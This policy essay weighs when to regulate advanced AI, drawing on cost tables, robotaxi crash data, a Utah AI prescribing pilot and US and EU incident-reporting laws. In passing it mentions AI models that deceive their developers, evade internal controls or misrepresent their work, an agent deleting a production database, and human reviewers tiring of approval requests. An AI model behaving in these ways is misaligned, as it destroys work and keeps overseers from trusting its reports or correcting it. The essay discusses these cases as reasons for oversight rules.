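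Like these industries, AI companies know things about their products that outsiders don't. Tran and colleagues describe a related danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information.

But the tobacco companies disputed deaths that had already occurred. Independent experts disagree about the most severe AI risks, so the uncertainty is largely real. AI companies have also published warnings about their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The California report states that it does not claim AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

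Climate change is the closer parallel, because scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could observe it. Good evidence of future harm can therefore come from a model of how the harm would arise. But those predictions rested on physics, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI will develop.

In all these examples, the danger also turned out to be real. A fair test would take every technology that once caused serious alarm and count how often the alarm was justified. It would include encryption, where officials' fears led to restrictions that the government later abandoned. Without such a count, the history shows that an industry can exploit uncertainty, but not how often people who call for more evidence are wrong.

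Tobacco also shows the danger of entrenching a bad rule. The companies lobbied for the mild warning of 1966 in place of stronger ones, and weak federal regulation then overrode tougher state efforts. An early rule can be too weak and keep out a better one, though opponents of early action usually worry about rules that are too strict.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule would cost society 10 units and completely prevent a possible harm. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the harm will cost 200 units. Lawmakers can pass the rule now or wait a year, during which 30% of the harm (60 units) will occur if the danger is real.

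| Choice | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it isn't | Average cost at a 10% chance | Average cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, act only if needed | 70 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 70 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never act | 200 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting is the best choice as long as lawmakers learn the truth during the year. If they learn nothing and pass no rule, waiting costs twice as much as acting now. At a 20% chance, acting now is better even if they would learn the truth by waiting, and the point at which acting now becomes better is about 14%. Below 5%, the rule costs more than the harm it would prevent on average, so lawmakers shouldn't pass it without new evidence.

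Lawmakers can't know in advance whether a year will settle the question. If the chance of danger is 10% and they would pass no rule without an answer by the end of the year, waiting is better than acting only if the year has at least a 77% chance of providing one. The wait after Newsom's veto produced useful evidence but no answer, which suggests that this threshold is hard to meet. Within nine months, several companies had raised their own estimates of the biological risk from their models, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Active Site published its trial 17 months after the veto, but the trial was too small to settle how much AI helps novices.

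How easily a rule can be repealed matters just as much. In the table, a rule costs 10 even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose instead that the rule costs only 2 of those 10 units in its first year, and that by the end of that year lawmakers will learn whether the danger exists and repeal the rule if it doesn't. At a 10% chance of danger, acting now then costs 2.8 on average, compared with 7 for waiting. Much of the case for waiting therefore depends on rules being hard to undo. Experience so far is mixed. Colorado replaced its AI law and the EU postponed part of its own, but both did so before the duties in question had taken effect.

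A rule may also fail to work. If it prevented only half the harm, acting now at a 10% chance would cost 20 on average, the same as never acting. Newsom raised this kind of objection when he complained about a false sense of security.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 10% and the 20%, and their tournament figures support them. The middle half of the experts' estimates spanned a factor of 48, while in the example a factor of less than three separates "don't pass the rule" from "pass it at once". Extinction would also do far more than 20 times the harm of most rules, so even a small probability could matter. No available forecast is precise enough to settle a choice like this one.

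But lawmakers who reject all the estimates still have to choose, and each choice makes sense only under certain assumptions. With these costs, waiting makes sense only if they think the danger is less than about 14% likely. If they state that assumption, other people can at least challenge it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of the disputes are about facts. People disagree about how likely a danger is, how quickly the harm would come, what a rule would cost and whether it would work. They also disagree about how much another year of research would reveal. Better evidence could narrow all these disagreements, although it may do little to settle how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is.

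Lawmakers who accept the same numbers could also disagree about how much weight to give large losses, without either side being mistaken about AI. At a 10% chance of danger, informed waiting has a lower average loss than acting now, but it carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 units. A lawmaker who counts a loss that large as twice as bad would put the average loss from waiting at 14 units and act now.

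The averages also don't show who bears each burden. The 10 units might fall on developers and researchers who have done nothing wrong, and the 200 on people who never used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan give great weight to the freedom of developers and researchers. Responding to the veto, Wiener stressed that companies building an extremely powerful technology would face no binding restrictions from US policymakers. More research can measure each burden, but it can't determine how to weigh one group's burden against the other's.

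The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. A person who says "the evidence is too weak" may mean that the danger is unlikely, or that the government has no right to restrict people until it can prove the danger, even if the danger is likely. Someone who holds the first view might change their mind if new evidence put the probability of the danger at 15%, while someone who holds the second might want something closer to proof.

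### Paying for information

Lawmakers can also pass a rule to produce evidence. If the danger is 10% likely, a year of waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth, and lawmakers will pass no rule if the truth remains unknown, then waiting costs 13.5 units on average. Acting now costs 10, so it is better. If a disclosure rule costs 1 unit and raises the chance of learning the truth to 90%, waiting with that rule costs 9.3 in total, which is slightly better than acting now. If disclosure raised the chance only to 60%, the total would be 13.2. Lawmakers who had already decided to wait would still benefit from the disclosure rule, but acting now would be better.

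Many people on both sides of this debate support rules meant to produce evidence. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues called for more transparency about advanced models and for reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules meant to produce evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who consider AI far more dangerous than they do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal".

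Critics of even these rules worry that they will create paperwork and lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if disclosure did lead to stricter rules, it would be because the information had persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer to the worry about stricter regulation, provided that lawmakers read the evidence fairly. The amount of paperwork depends on the particular rule, and small companies may find it harder to comply than the developers that made those promises.

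The agreement is weaker when harm could come quickly. If all 200 units of harm would occur within the year, then at a 10% chance of danger the expected loss from waiting is 20 units, and a disclosure rule that produced evidence only at the end of the year would raise it to 21. People who support every disclosure rule can therefore still disagree about limiting AI now. Those who expect a sudden catastrophe may want limits, while those who expect harm to build slowly, with time to respond, may oppose them.

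## Which rules would produce the missing evidence?

Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both driverless vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance. Anyone can download the reports, so outsiders can compare an AI system in production with people who do the same job, which is still rare.

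Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, says its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Waymo's own staff produced those figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies up to the end of 2024 and had 736 after removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify. Many described scratches that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read every description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had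 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

This comparison was possible only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report miles driven. Cruise, a rival that has since closed, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was many or few without knowing its mileage. They recommend that companies report mileage every month for each location.

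Companies also remove details they regard as confidential. They deleted some text from nearly all the crash descriptions and all of it from a few. Teoh and colleagues would ban complete removal and replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard codes. Codes would also reduce the work of using the data, since researchers won't be able to keep reading every description as fleets grow.

In 2025, NHTSA reduced companies' costs by raising the threshold for reporting minor damage, which removes mostly noise from the data. It also stopped requiring reports of some crashes in which a car with driver assistance was towed away. Consumer Reports criticised this second change, which leaves out crashes that might reveal a fault.

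Some companies will leave embarrassing facts out of their reports. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first reports, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million the following year. Without investigators and fines, a reporting rule would favour companies that conceal their worst crashes.

### Safer than which drivers?

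The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human crash rate, and the two studies use very different rates for some cities.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | The same, Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

Waymo raises the human rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment multiplies the rate by about 1.47 (1/0.68), which could explain the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco is probably due to location. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area.

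Waymo's adjustment makes sense, but it relies on a statistical model and on a national estimate of unreported crashes that may not fit every city. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by the institute's. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage by area, so other researchers can rerun the calculation.

People also disagree about whether the average driver is a good enough standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low", and the average does include drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right baseline for asking whether robotaxis have made the roads safer so far, but it can't show whether they are as safe as they reasonably could be.

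The data are weak evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the institute's study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million, but a fleet that matched the human rate would have about a one-in-three chance of doing the same. The larger mileage to June 2026 is more informative, but Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The results also come from pre-mapped city roads, as Quartz (2026) points out, so they may not apply elsewhere.

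A crash count also misses harm without a collision, such as when a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance without touching it. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If regulators judged companies by crashes alone, a car that stopped whenever it was unsure would be rated well.

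### Releasing a system in stages

Regulators can also require evidence as a condition of wider use. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

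If the doctor finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate under the 3/n rule is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The first stage protects patients well against a bad system. A system that was wrong 10% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake within 100 prescriptions, and the doctor could stop the incorrect prescription before the patient got the cream.

Both limits assume that the doctor notices every error. If the doctor notices only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as approval requests accumulated, and a doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions may also read the next one less carefully. Utah could measure how often doctors miss errors by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients.

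Some errors don't show up in the record. A patient may not mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne treatments, and a doctor who reviews the same answers as the AI won't know about it either. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. Reviews of prescriptions can miss people the system wrongly turned away. Phoning patients a few weeks later, as Penda Health did in Nairobi, would catch some of these problems.

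The chance of catching an error depends on the size of the weekly sample. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and an update introduces an error that affects 1% of patients. The doctor has an 18% chance of seeing a case each week. On average, the error would go unnoticed for more than five weeks and affect over 50 people. A state that wants early warning should make the sample larger after every update.

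The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, similarly calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual rollout like that for new drugs. Such trials would need a comparison group, because users' mental health can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A gradual rollout also makes people who would benefit wait, and it works poorly for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

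### Fifteen objectives

The crash rule and the Utah pilot each cover one use of AI. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 objectives for advanced AI in general and checked which ones Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US had met by February 2025.

| Group | Objective | Fully met by |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Set up a government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
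| Documents about the model | Register it with the government | China, EU, South Korea |
| | Describe its intended uses and scale | EU |
| | Report the computing resources used | Nobody |
| Documents about its risks | Assess the risks internally | EU, South Korea |
| | Get an independent risk assessment | Nobody |
| | Plan how to reduce the risks | EU |
| | Monitor and report on use after release | EU |
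| | Describe security measures | EU |
| | Document how to shut the model down | Nobody |
| Accountability | Give the public and regulators access to the documents | Nobody |
| | Let courts compare them with other developers' documents | Nobody |
| Other practices | Label AI-generated content | China |
| | Protect whistleblowers | China, EU |
| | Report serious incidents | EU |

Of the 15 measures, the EU had fully enacted nine and the US one. Brazil had proposed several but enacted none. The count is based on rules on paper, including EU duties that had not yet begun, so it doesn't show how much evidence any government was getting.

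Much of the change since then has come from US states. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and California's also protects whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such plans. In February 2025, no government fully required independent assessment, but Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

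Nine of the objectives call for developers to document something, and companies can learn to write good documents without making their models safer. Casper and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to prevent this. If courts can compare developers' precautions, each developer has a reason to match the best ones. But developers might instead copy wording that has already satisfied a court.

A statement is harder to fake if later events can prove it wrong. A regulator could require each developer to forecast, before release, how often a model will invent facts or misrepresent its work, and then have someone else measure the rates in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation already produces such forecasts, but outsiders can't check them.

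Users have good reason to want their conversations kept private. As a compromise, approved researchers could run their own grading software on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Nobody outside the company would read the conversations, and the company couldn't choose the grader. Researchers would still have to trust the company to give them a fair sample, so a regulator would need the power to inspect how the company drew it.

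### What must AI companies report now?

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Report goes to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
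| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public gets | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No regular report |

SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than the EU does. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU's definition includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious property damage and breaches of fundamental rights. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, the developer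 would probably have to report it in the EU but not in California.

SB 53 would not have covered Replit's deleted database or Claude Code's blocked upload, since neither injured anybody. NHTSA, by contrast, at first collected so many reports of minor scratches that researchers had to discard most of them. But discarding minor reports is easier than learning from incidents that nobody reported, and near misses are far more common than disasters. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for near misses in US aviation since 1976, and it removes names before sharing the reports. A similar system for AI could take reports from employees as well as companies.

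None of the three laws requires a company to report how much people used its model, the equivalent of Waymo's mileage. If two developers each reported ten incidents in a year, but one's model completed a hundred times as many tasks, that model's incident rate per task would be a hundredth of the other's. The regulator would see only two identical totals. Usage figures may be commercially sensitive, but a company could give them to the regulator in confidence or publish them in broad bands.

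The penalties are also small relative to the developers' revenue. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of that revenue. Whistleblower protection matters more for AI than for cars, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, while only the developer may know that a model evaded its controls inside the company. SB 53 does require developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials will get some information even if nobody reports an incident.

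SB 53 has a sensible compromise on trade secrets. Developers may remove confidential details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones.

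| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| What a developer must do | Undergo evaluation, but meet no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards |
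| Other main feature | The least prescriptive of the three | Makes the administration's current approach formal | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the other two will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Clearing committee doesn't guarantee a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require incident reports and outside audits.

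All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on how courts interpreted the act, it could have ended incident reporting in California and New York just as the first yearly summaries were due.

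The SAFE AI Act would probably produce the most new evidence. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, so the government would learn about systems that the public may not see for months. Independent organisations could do this too, but only if the law gave them the same access. However, most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

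It is less clear whether government staff or private organisations would make better testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different framework, warns that a requirement to test every new model is effective only if the agency has enough staff to keep up. But it also notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

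Supporters of private testing think competition will help testers keep up with the technology. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom calls for a market of independent verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Accountability is essential because lenient verifiers will attract more customers if developers can choose and pay their own. But a regulator can hold verifiers to account only if it knows how the models they approved behaved after release. It would need incident reports and usage figures for every approved model.
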